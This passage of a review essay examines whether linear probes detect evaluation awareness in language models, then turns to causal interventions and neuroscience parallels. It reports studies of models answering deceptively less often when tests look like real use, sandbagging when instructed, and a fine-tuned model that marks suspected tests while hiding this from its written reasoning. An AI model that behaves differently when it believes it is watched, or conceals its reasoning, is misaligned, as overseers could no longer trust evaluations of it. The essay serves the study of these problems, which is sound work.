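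Rewriting the ShareGPT requests in formal, impersonal language without changing their layout left about 0% classified as tests. Adding benchmark layout to the formal language raised the figure to 88–91%. While rewriting, DeepSeek-V3 had sometimes filled in an "Answer:" field, which real benchmark questions leave out. Before Devbunova removed these answers, only 55–70% of the reformatted requests were classified as tests, so the answers had lowered the measured effect of layout.

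### What the four cells control only in part

Devbunova interprets the paired probe's success as a sign that a probe can learn purpose once format no longer predicts it, but the probe could have learned source instead. As the table shows, both groups of requests began as ShareGPT conversations and neither group of tests did, so a probe that tracked source would give the same results as one that tracked purpose. Within the benchmark format, DeepSeek-V3 also wrote all of the requests and none of the tests, so a probe could tell them apart by recognising DeepSeek's wording.

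The free-form tests are the weakest cell. An opening line from a MuTual dialogue tests nothing without the question that normally comes with it. Devbunova partly concedes this by calling the cell a proxy. Even a probe that tracked purpose perfectly might reasonably classify such a line as ordinary conversation, so the standard probe's 0% on this cell is poor evidence against purpose. The case for format rests mainly on the reformatted requests.

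Length is also only partly controlled. Devbunova matched prompt length between the two cells used to train the standard probe, with 1,076 prompts in each, but the reformatted requests are slightly longer and the MuTual lines are shorter.

Another result counts against the idea that the paired probe learned to detect purpose. Devbunova ran both probes on 920 harmful requests from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. All of these requests are test items, but both probes classified every one as deployment, so the paired probe's near-perfect scores did not carry over to tests from a new source.

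A deeper problem is that the labels record each prompt's intended purpose, while the claim is about what the model takes the prompt to be. If Llama takes every multiple-choice question to be a test, a probe that flags a user request reformatted as multiple choice may be correctly reading a mistaken judgement. Harding's criteria for a representation require that such mistakes be possible.

Models seem to judge by format. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked open models to classify the prompts in Devbunova's data set, and the best reached an AUROC of only 0.622. Gemma 2 9B recognised over 90% of the tests in benchmark format but misclassified nearly all the requests in that format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, sorted the reasons that six models of up to 14 billion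 parameters gave for their classifications. Layout and artificial-looking details made up more than 90% of the reasons from the smallest models and about 60% from the larger ones, which more often cited known benchmarks or the apparent intent of the prompt. These reasons agree with the pattern of errors, though stated reasons may not match the computation that produced an answer.

### The wording that defines the probe

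Researchers build many evaluation-awareness probes by contrasting prompts that announce a test with prompts that announce ordinary use. Noël asked how much the result depends on the wording of those announcements. He wrote six announcements of each kind, paired them in all 36 ways, and wrapped each pair around identical task text. Each pair gave one direction per layer. He tested these directions on the SAD prompts and, as in earlier work, scored each pair by the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer.

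For four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending only on the wording. It was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15. Chance can easily distort a correlation over four models, but the slopes were similar when Noël recomputed them on separate halves of the SAD prompts. Two other model families also showed both positive and negative correlations. Earlier studies' choice of prompts could therefore explain the opposite trends they reported.

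The directions also varied with the wording. Two directions built with the same wording but different questions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions built with different wordings averaged 0.37. In the main analysis, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Most of the rest came from the wording and from how each model responded to each wording, so adding more test questions would hardly help to rank the models. Noël estimates that a reliable ranking would take about nine or ten wordings, and more under less favourable assumptions.

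He also built a stricter control than a random direction. For a probe made from paired answers, with activations *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ for question *i*, he computed

*d* = (1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ),

where each *s*ᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. This keeps the questions and the procedure but destroys the meaning of the direction. Because the score takes the best layer and ignores the sign, even a meaningless direction can do well. On four of Manek's models, the control reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score of 0.190 was below the control's average, which was 0.220 or 0.203 depending on how the prompts were laid out.

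These figures show that Nguyen and colleagues' random baseline of 0.517 was too lenient. The researchers tested the random direction at the layer they had already chosen for the probe, which was the probe's best of 80 layers on the same SAD prompts. The figures do not apply directly to Nguyen and colleagues' 0.816, which is much further from 0.5 and comes from a much larger model.

### Signals that survive rewriting

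Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, treated the yes/no probe as a measure of realism and used it to make tests look more like deployment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven versions of each of 371 role-playing scenarios, all meant to keep the task. It was told to remove headings and labels and merge everything into one conversational paragraph. The researchers kept the version with the most deployment-like score, or the original if none improved on it.

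The share of prompts that the probe classified as deployment rose from 14.8% to 26.4%. Some increase was guaranteed, since the procedure could never lower a prompt's score. All 371 prompts were still test items, so if the probe tracked purpose, its classifications should not have changed. This result adds to the evidence that it tracks format. But the probe still classified nearly three quarters of the rewritten prompts as tests, so it must respond to something besides headings and labels, although that could be the artificial content of the scenarios.

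The rewrites also lowered the share of deceptive answers, by 23 to 39 percentage points in five of six models and by a statistically insignificant 2.7 points in the sixth. Xiong and colleagues attribute the drop to evaluation awareness, but in the example they print, the rewrite also changes the model's task. The original prompt casts the model as an employee spreading rumours about a colleague, while the rewritten prompt comes from a user who wants advice on how to spread such rumours. A model might play a liar in the first case and decline to help one in the second without distinguishing tests from deployment.

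Nayan and colleagues make the strongest case for a signal that doesn't depend on format. They trained probes on SAD prompts and tested them on rewritten versions of held-out prompts. The AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above at every level of rewriting, even where Gemma 2 9B's accuracy at classifying the prompts fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. They conclude that the rewriting disrupts the model's answers but leaves its internal representation intact. The probes are robust to paraphrase, but paraphrasing a prompt does not give it the format or source of the other class, and the words alone nearly separate the two classes in the original set. Nayan and colleagues used Devbunova's crossed prompts to test the models' answers but not the probes, so the result does not show how these probes would treat a user request in benchmark format.

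In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) removed format from the training contrast instead. Their 16 pairs of prompts differ in whether the model is told that it is talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. The resulting probes had a best-layer AUROC above 0.7 in all six models tested, but the scoring set compared WildChat conversations with items from an honesty benchmark, so format again differed between the two classes. They also steered four models toward "evaluator" by adding the direction to their activations during generation. This made the models mention being tested more often, raising the average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. A direction that represented only layout would not obviously have this effect, but one that represented only the topic of evaluation might.

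### Harmfulness and refusal: two encodings found

Separating two factors can also reveal that a network encodes both. Language models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a probe that distinguishes the two groups may be detecting either the harmfulness of the request or the model's upcoming refusal. Harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses separate these two factors.

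*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compares activations at the end of the user's instruction with activations in the fixed template text between each instruction and the reply. The study examined the template text because models refuse less often without it. At the end of the instruction, activations cluster by whether the request is harmful, while in the template text they cluster by whether the model refuses. When the model answers a harmful request, its activations therefore tend to resemble those for refused harmful requests at the end of the instruction and those for answered harmless requests in the template text. The two groupings are not always strongly correlated, so they don't reflect a single property.

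This comparison was possible because both labels can be checked for every item. People can judge whether a request is harmful and see from the reply whether it was refused. For evaluation awareness, we would need to know whether the model believed a particular prompt was a test, and nothing in an ordinary reply reveals that.

### A marker for what the model recognised

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to supply that label. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on fictional documents about a family of models that put the sign § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep the sign but stop discussing tests in its written reasoning. They then varied the system prompt's description of the situation and kept the questions the same. The table gives the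 percentage of answers containing §.

| Questions from | No statement | "An evaluation" | "Not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MMLU** (multiple-choice exam) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| **HarmBench** (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| **WildChat** (real conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

The first column shows how much the model relies on format when it has no other cue. In the other two, the marker appears and disappears while the format stays the same, so it is not simply a format detector. However, the marker may depend partly on the word "evaluation". Telling the model that it was deployed left the rate on MMLU at 98.3%.

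Donnelly and colleagues built ten linear probes on the original model and used them to predict, within each of four data sets, which prompts would lead to the marker. This removes most of the differences in source and format that help a probe separate benchmarks from chats. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across the four sets. It reached 0.794 on WildChat and 0.850 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, but only 0.512 and 0.527 on the two sets designed to study evaluation awareness. The BBH score is doubtful because the first word of the prompt, "Answer" or "Make", predicted the marker there with an AUROC of 0.973. Four probes built from contrasting statements, like those of Heidari and colleagues, had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56.

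One of those four directions nevertheless affected the marker when the researchers added it to the activations. On HarmBench, pushing towards "evaluation" raised the marker's rate from 5.0% to 40.8%. So a direction can influence whether the model treats a prompt as a test and still be a poor guide to whether it has done so. The probes may also have scored low because fine-tuning changed the activations they were built to read. The study covers only one trained model.

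### What one can say about the original claim

Probes can distinguish benchmark prompts from user conversations in many models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe trained on that contrast classifies prompts by format when format and purpose conflict. Nobody has yet run the original yes/no probe on Llama 3.3 70B with fully crossed prompts, so its score of 0.816 could reflect purpose, format, source or some mixture.

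The inference that deception tests look artificial to the model is even weaker. The probe flagged 94% of the sandbagging prompts, but these included multiple-choice questions, which a format detector would also flag. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the set with the lowest rate, 37%, was flagged less often because its entries are short and resemble real situations.

Saying that a model "knows" it is being tested also implies that it can use that information. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge, then tried to undo the effect by adding the probe's direction to the activations. This recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while a sentence telling the model that it was in deployment recovered 83%. They suspect that the model does not use the representation they found when it underperforms in this way.

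The reported growth with model size has held up somewhat better. When Noël corrected the correlation for the advantage of choosing the best layer, it fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. But the original study used one contrast, and Noël's results show that another wording might have reversed the trend.

None of this shows that models fail to recognise tests. Before fine-tuning, Donnelly and colleagues' model wrote in its reasoning on 34.5% of MMLU prompts that it seemed to be answering a test question. At present, models' written output is better evidence of evaluation awareness than probe results are.

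## How a dissociating test can mislead, and the check for each fault

In Devbunova's crossed prompts, format no longer varied with purpose, but the source of the prompts still did. Dissociating tests often have flaws like this because it is hard to change one property of an item without changing others.

### A third factor changes with the one varied

Swapping the nouns in "The chef chopped the onion" changes each noun's role, but it also makes the sentence much less probable. The lower probability probably affects activity in a language model trained to predict text, and in the brain of a person reading the sentence in a scanner. A difference in activity between the two versions could therefore reflect surprise instead of role.

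Comparing the two nouns helps to separate these explanations.

| What the activity marks | *Chef* | *Onion* |
|---|---|---|
| **Subjects** | Higher in the original sentence | Higher in the swapped sentence |
| **Surprise** | Higher in the swapped sentence | Higher in the swapped sentence |

If the activity changes in the same direction for both nouns, it probably tracks surprise. A researcher who looked only at *onion* could not tell whether it did.

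If surprise affects subjects and objects equally, it cancels out of the comparison between them in a crossed design with equal numbers in each cell. It still affects the comparison between matched and conflict nouns, because the conflict nouns are the surprising ones. A probe that separates matched from conflict nouns, described earlier as a test for a conjunctive code, may therefore be detecting surprise.

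One check is a control sentence that is about as surprising as the swapped one but keeps the usual roles. "The chef chopped the cloud" is improbable, but its subject is still animate and its object inanimate. If this sentence changes the activity as much as the swap does, surprise is enough to explain the result. Frankland and Greene largely avoided the problem by using only animals, so either noun could plausibly be the doer.

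A second contrast, built in a different way, provides another check. A passive sentence changes the grammatical subject without making the event absurd, although it adds words and is less common. If a probe passes both tests, a third factor could explain its success only if it accompanied both changes. Relying on one contrast is risky. In Noël's results, the apparent effect of model size on evaluation awareness reversed when he changed the wording.

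A third factor can also affect an intervention. *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* describes an experiment on a visual area whose neurons respond to the direction of motion. The researchers electrically stimulated only sites with strong direction tuning while animals judged direction. A site's influence on the judgements depended on its tuning to binocular disparity, a depth cue irrelevant to the task. If the researchers had stimulated only sites with one kind of disparity tuning, they would have got a misleading estimate of how much direction-tuned neurons contribute.

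### Unnatural items and long training

A system may handle "The onion chopped the chef" differently from ordinary sentences, for instance by treating it as an error. A sign of this is a result that appears with constructed conflict items but not with natural ones.

Conflict items such as "shops have owners" do occur naturally, though they are rare. The probes of Papadimitriou and colleagues classified swapped nouns accurately and also improved on natural conflict nouns, so the strangeness of the swapped sentences cannot explain the whole result.

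A dissociating test needs both natural and constructed items because the two have different weaknesses. Natural conflict items contain an unusual selection of words, such as *company*, which is inanimate but often a subject. Constructed items use the same words in both roles but can sound odd. A result that holds for both kinds is less likely to be caused by either weakness.

Long training can also mislead, because it may create the code that the researcher then finds. The monkey in the wrist experiment had trained for more than eight years. *Cognitive experience alters cortical involvement in goal-directed navigation* tested the effect of training history in mice that navigated a virtual maze. Silencing the posterior parietal or retrosplenial cortex had little effect in mice trained only on a simple task, but mice that had previously learned more complex tasks, with delays or changing rules,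 needed both areas for the same simple task. Neurons in those areas were also more selective in these mice.

This complicates the result from Kira and colleagues, who found few neurons that mixed two cues in untrained mice. They used the comparison with trained mice to rule out a purely visual explanation, but the difference could also mean that training produced the mixed code. The untrained mice also did not have to make a choice, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. A better check would be to give animals with different training histories the same task, or to record from the same animals throughout learning.

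Training a probe does not change the network, so this problem arises in AI mainly when researchers fine-tune a model for the experiment. In that case, they can repeat the test on the original model.

### The experimenter's factors may not be the system's own

A unit in Othello-GPT that is active for the current player's discs and inactive for the opponent's would look conjunctive if a researcher described the board by disc colour and whose turn it is. The unit would be active for about half of the discs of each colour and about half of the discs on each player's turns, so an analysis of variance would show no main effect of colour or turn and would attribute all the variation to their interaction. If the researcher instead used ownership and turn as the factors, ownership would explain all the variation.

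Neuroscientists call a cell's response to a combination of variables mixed selectivity. In *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022) explain that the term usually refers to nonlinear combinations, in which the response to one variable depends on another. Nonlinear mixing lets a simple downstream readout extract many more combinations of the variables. Mixed selectivity also seems to be common. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* reports that most neurons within a region are multifunctional.

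The Othello example suggests that some apparent mixing comes from the experimenter's choice of factors. Park (2026), in *Reframing Neural Selectivity Through Feature–Representation Compatibility*, showed this with hidden units in deep networks, which appeared nonlinearly mixed when described by features the experimenter chose but mostly linear when described by features built to match the population's activity. Because the units were artificial, the result shows that the mistake is possible but not how often neuroscientists make it.

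Redescription can mislead because a researcher can invent a feature that makes any response look simple. For example, a neuron that responds to only one trial type in the maze of Kira and colleagues is perfectly selective for "black first, then black on the left". A new description therefore needs support from data that did not suggest it. Ownership has that support in Othello-GPT, because it works for every square and also predicts the effects of interventions.

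The opposite mistake is to call a neuron selective after testing too few factors. Vaccari and colleagues warn that some supposedly selective neurons may actually be mixed. They describe recordings from the parietal cortex of a paralysed patient who imagined or attempted movements of the left or right hand or shoulder. Different groups of neurons represented the hand and the shoulder, but within each group the neurons mixed information about the side of the body and whether the movement was imagined or attempted. An experimenter who varied only the body part would have found "hand neurons" and "shoulder neurons" and missed that they also carried information about the other two factors.

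Whether researchers call a neuron selective or mixed depends partly on how they describe the factors it encodes. Vaccari and colleagues point out that researchers may call a neuron selective if it encodes position, although position consists of separate *x* and *y* coordinates, and mixed if it encodes position and context. The check is to vary more factors, repeat the analysis under at least one other description, and report selectivity only relative to the factors tested.

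### Information that the system does not use

A probe can be right about what the activations encode even if that information has no effect on behaviour. In *Epiphenomenal representations of abstract rules in a connectionist model*, AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2022) trained an agent with a recurrent network and a separate memory on a standard task from monkey research, in which an abstract rule determines how to respond to a pair of pictures. Units that encoded the rule emerged in the recurrent network, much as they do in brains, but removing them barely affected performance. Removing other units in the same network could severely impair performance.

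The result shows that a representation may not drive behaviour even if researchers can record it in an area and damage to that area impairs the task. Neuroscientists often infer from these two conditions that it does. Both conditions hold for the recurrent network, but the agent did not rely on the network's rule units.

Neural recordings suggest that brains also have activity that the task at hand does not need. Tremblay, Testard and colleagues (2022), in *Non-necessary neural activity in the primate cortex*, recorded from part of the monkey prefrontal cortex during four tasks. Earlier studies had found that damage to this area impaired only one of the tasks, but tuning to the task variables was as common and as strong in the other three. *Task-dependent changes in the large-scale dynamics and necessity of cortical regions* (2019) found widespread activity that built up during a visually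 guided task, but of the areas tested on the brain's upper surface, only a few impaired performance when silenced.

A good probe score is also weak evidence that a language model handles grammar well. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of probe on 32 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters to recover the grammatical links between words. They then tested the models on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence. A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

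None of the probes' scores significantly predicted the models' accuracy over the whole benchmark. For four difficult groups of sentences, the researchers also checked whether a probe had found the link that mattered, such as the one between a subject and its verb. In three of the groups, the probe's success matched the model's on only about 40–60% of items for most models.

The exception was agreement between words such as *himself* and the nouns they refer to, where two of the three probes did predict accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues suspected that a third factor, the general quality of a model's activations, could improve both the probe's score and the model's accuracy, so they trained a control probe to recover similarities between word meanings that do not depend on context. Including the control's score hardly changed the estimated effect for one of the two probes (from 0.165 to 0.168),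 so the control does not explain the exception. They still doubt the result because they ran many tests and the control probe unexpectedly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms.

The study shows that a probe score is a poor substitute for testing the behaviour. It does not show that the models ignore grammatical information, because it compared models without changing their activations, and a difference in probe scores may reflect how easily a probe can read the information.

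Probes can also miss activations that affect a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects in images. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions changed the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the activations at those positions, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

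### Changing one factor and leaving the other intact

The remedy is an intervention on the representation of one factor, like the edits that changed a disc's owner in Othello-GPT. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, provide 29 tasks for testing such interventions on grammar. Each task consists of paired sentence openings that differ in one factor, for example:

- "The author near the senators", which should continue with *is*
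- "The authors near the senators", which should continue with *are*

Only the number of the subject changes. *Senators*, a distractor that could mislead a model into choosing the wrong verb, stays plural in both.

The researchers run the model on both openings and record the activations **h**₁ and **h**₂ at the same layer and corresponding word. They then run the first opening again, replacing **h**₁ with

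**h**₁ + [(**h**₂ − **h**₁)·**a**] **a**,

where **a** is a direction of length 1 that is supposed to encode the subject's number. This gives the activation the second sentence's value along **a** and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. If the model uses that direction, it should now favour *are*.

Arora and colleagues measure the effect as the change in log-odds. If the model favours *is* by 8 to 1 before the intervention and *are* by 3 to 1 after it, the odds have changed by a factor of 24, so the effect is ln 24 ≈ 3.2. A direction with no influence scores 0. They compared several ways of finding **a**, including a linear probe and distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts **a** until the intervention makes the model give the desired answers.

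DAS has an unfair advantage because it learns from the model's outputs. To measure this advantage, the researchers replaced the correct continuations with arbitrary words, *dog* and *give*. They then subtracted the effect on these words from the effect on the real task. The table gives the averages for Pythia-6.9B, the largest model tested.

| How the researchers found the direction | Effect on the real task | After subtracting the effect with arbitrary words |
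|---|---|---|
| **DAS** | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| **Linear probe** | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| **Difference of means** | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| **Random direction** | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS had by far the largest effect, but much of it came from the method's ability to make the model give almost any answer. After correcting for this, the linear probe did best. Its direction influences the model far more than a random one does, which ordinary probe accuracy could not have shown.

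An intervention can change the other factor even when the sentences are paired. In the earlier example of a network that encodes animacy twice as strongly as role, *onion* has coordinates (−2, −1) as an object and (−2, 1) as a subject. The probe trained on matched cells points along (2, 1). An intervention along that direction, meant to turn the object into a subject, moves the activation only to (−1.2, −0.6). Role changes by 0.4 instead of 2, and animacy, which should stay fixed, changes by 0.8. Using the true role direction gives (−2, 1).

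Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both kinds of error. Completeness is how fully an intervention makes the intended change, and selectivity is how well it leaves another property alone. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for something else.) They altered BERT's representation of the subject's grammatical number in Wikipedia sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". The other property was the number of the noun just before the verb, here *keys*.

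They scored the altered activations with separate validation probes, trained on data in which the two properties were independent. Some of the results for BERT's last layer are below, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| **AlterRep**, which reverses the property using linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| **FGSM**, which reverses it using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 |
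| **INLP**, which removes it using linear probes | 0.33 | 0.78 |

No method was reliable at every layer. Nonlinear methods did better in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did better in the last three. Strengthening an intervention generally improved completeness but reduced selectivity.

INLP's low score may be partly due to the measurement. Changing a noun's number gives a real sentence, with *boys* in place of *boy*, but no English noun lacks number, so the validation probes had no suitable examples of removal to learn from. A test at one layer can also miss incomplete removal. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that probes can often recover a property from later layers after researchers have removed it from an earlier one.

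Truong describes a further control for removal, which is to delete the same number of randomly chosen directions. If that impairs the model just as much, the original drop in performance can't be attributed to removing the property in particular.

### When an intervention gives the right answer for the wrong reason

An altered activation can itself be an unnatural test item. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with natural activations that fill a circle of radius *r*. The points (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (*r*, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is about 1.41*r* from the centre and so outside the circle. They found similar departures from natural activations with three common intervention methods in real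 networks.

Some departures from ordinary activations are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others may activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. If so, getting the expected answer is not evidence about how the model normally works.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. They set each new unit's threshold just above the highest input it received from any benchmark prompt, so the pathways stayed inactive and left the model's normal decisions unchanged. They switched the pathways off during an intervention to see whether its success depended on them. When DAS had trained with the more easily detectable kinds of pathway present, 81–100% of its successes in a task of choosing between *he* and *she* came mainly through the planted pathways.

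One way to check for these false successes is to restrict the later units to the ranges they have when the model gives the same answer naturally, then measure how much of the decision disappears. This worked better than measuring how far an altered activation lay from natural ones, which did not reliably identify false successes. The range check separated false from genuine successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units outside their usual ranges. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

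Without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models relied on units outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on one grammatical task when the researchers prevented DAS from using the directions that normally carry the answer. The problem may therefore be uncommon in ordinary use but much more likely when a flexible method has to find another route.

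Too much flexibility can make an intervention meaningless. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, researchers can align any algorithm perfectly with any network if they place no limit on how the network may encode the algorithm's variables. Its experiments achieved nearly perfect alignment even for networks with random weights. Restricting the method to linear encodings avoids this, but the restriction is justified only if researchers have reason to expect the network to use them.

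Interventions on brains are much less precise. Silencing one area can affect others connected to it, and the animal may recover by using a different area. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, for example, carry signals about accumulating evidence, but *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* recounts that silencing them did not affect monkeys' judgements of motion. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, did find a bias in monkeys' decisions after silencing parietal cortex, but it faded within 30 minutes and became weaker in later sessions. Averaging over a long session could have hidden it. The same caution applies to the lesion studies behind the result from Tremblay and colleagues, because an animal that performs normally after damage may have learned to manage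 without an area it once used.
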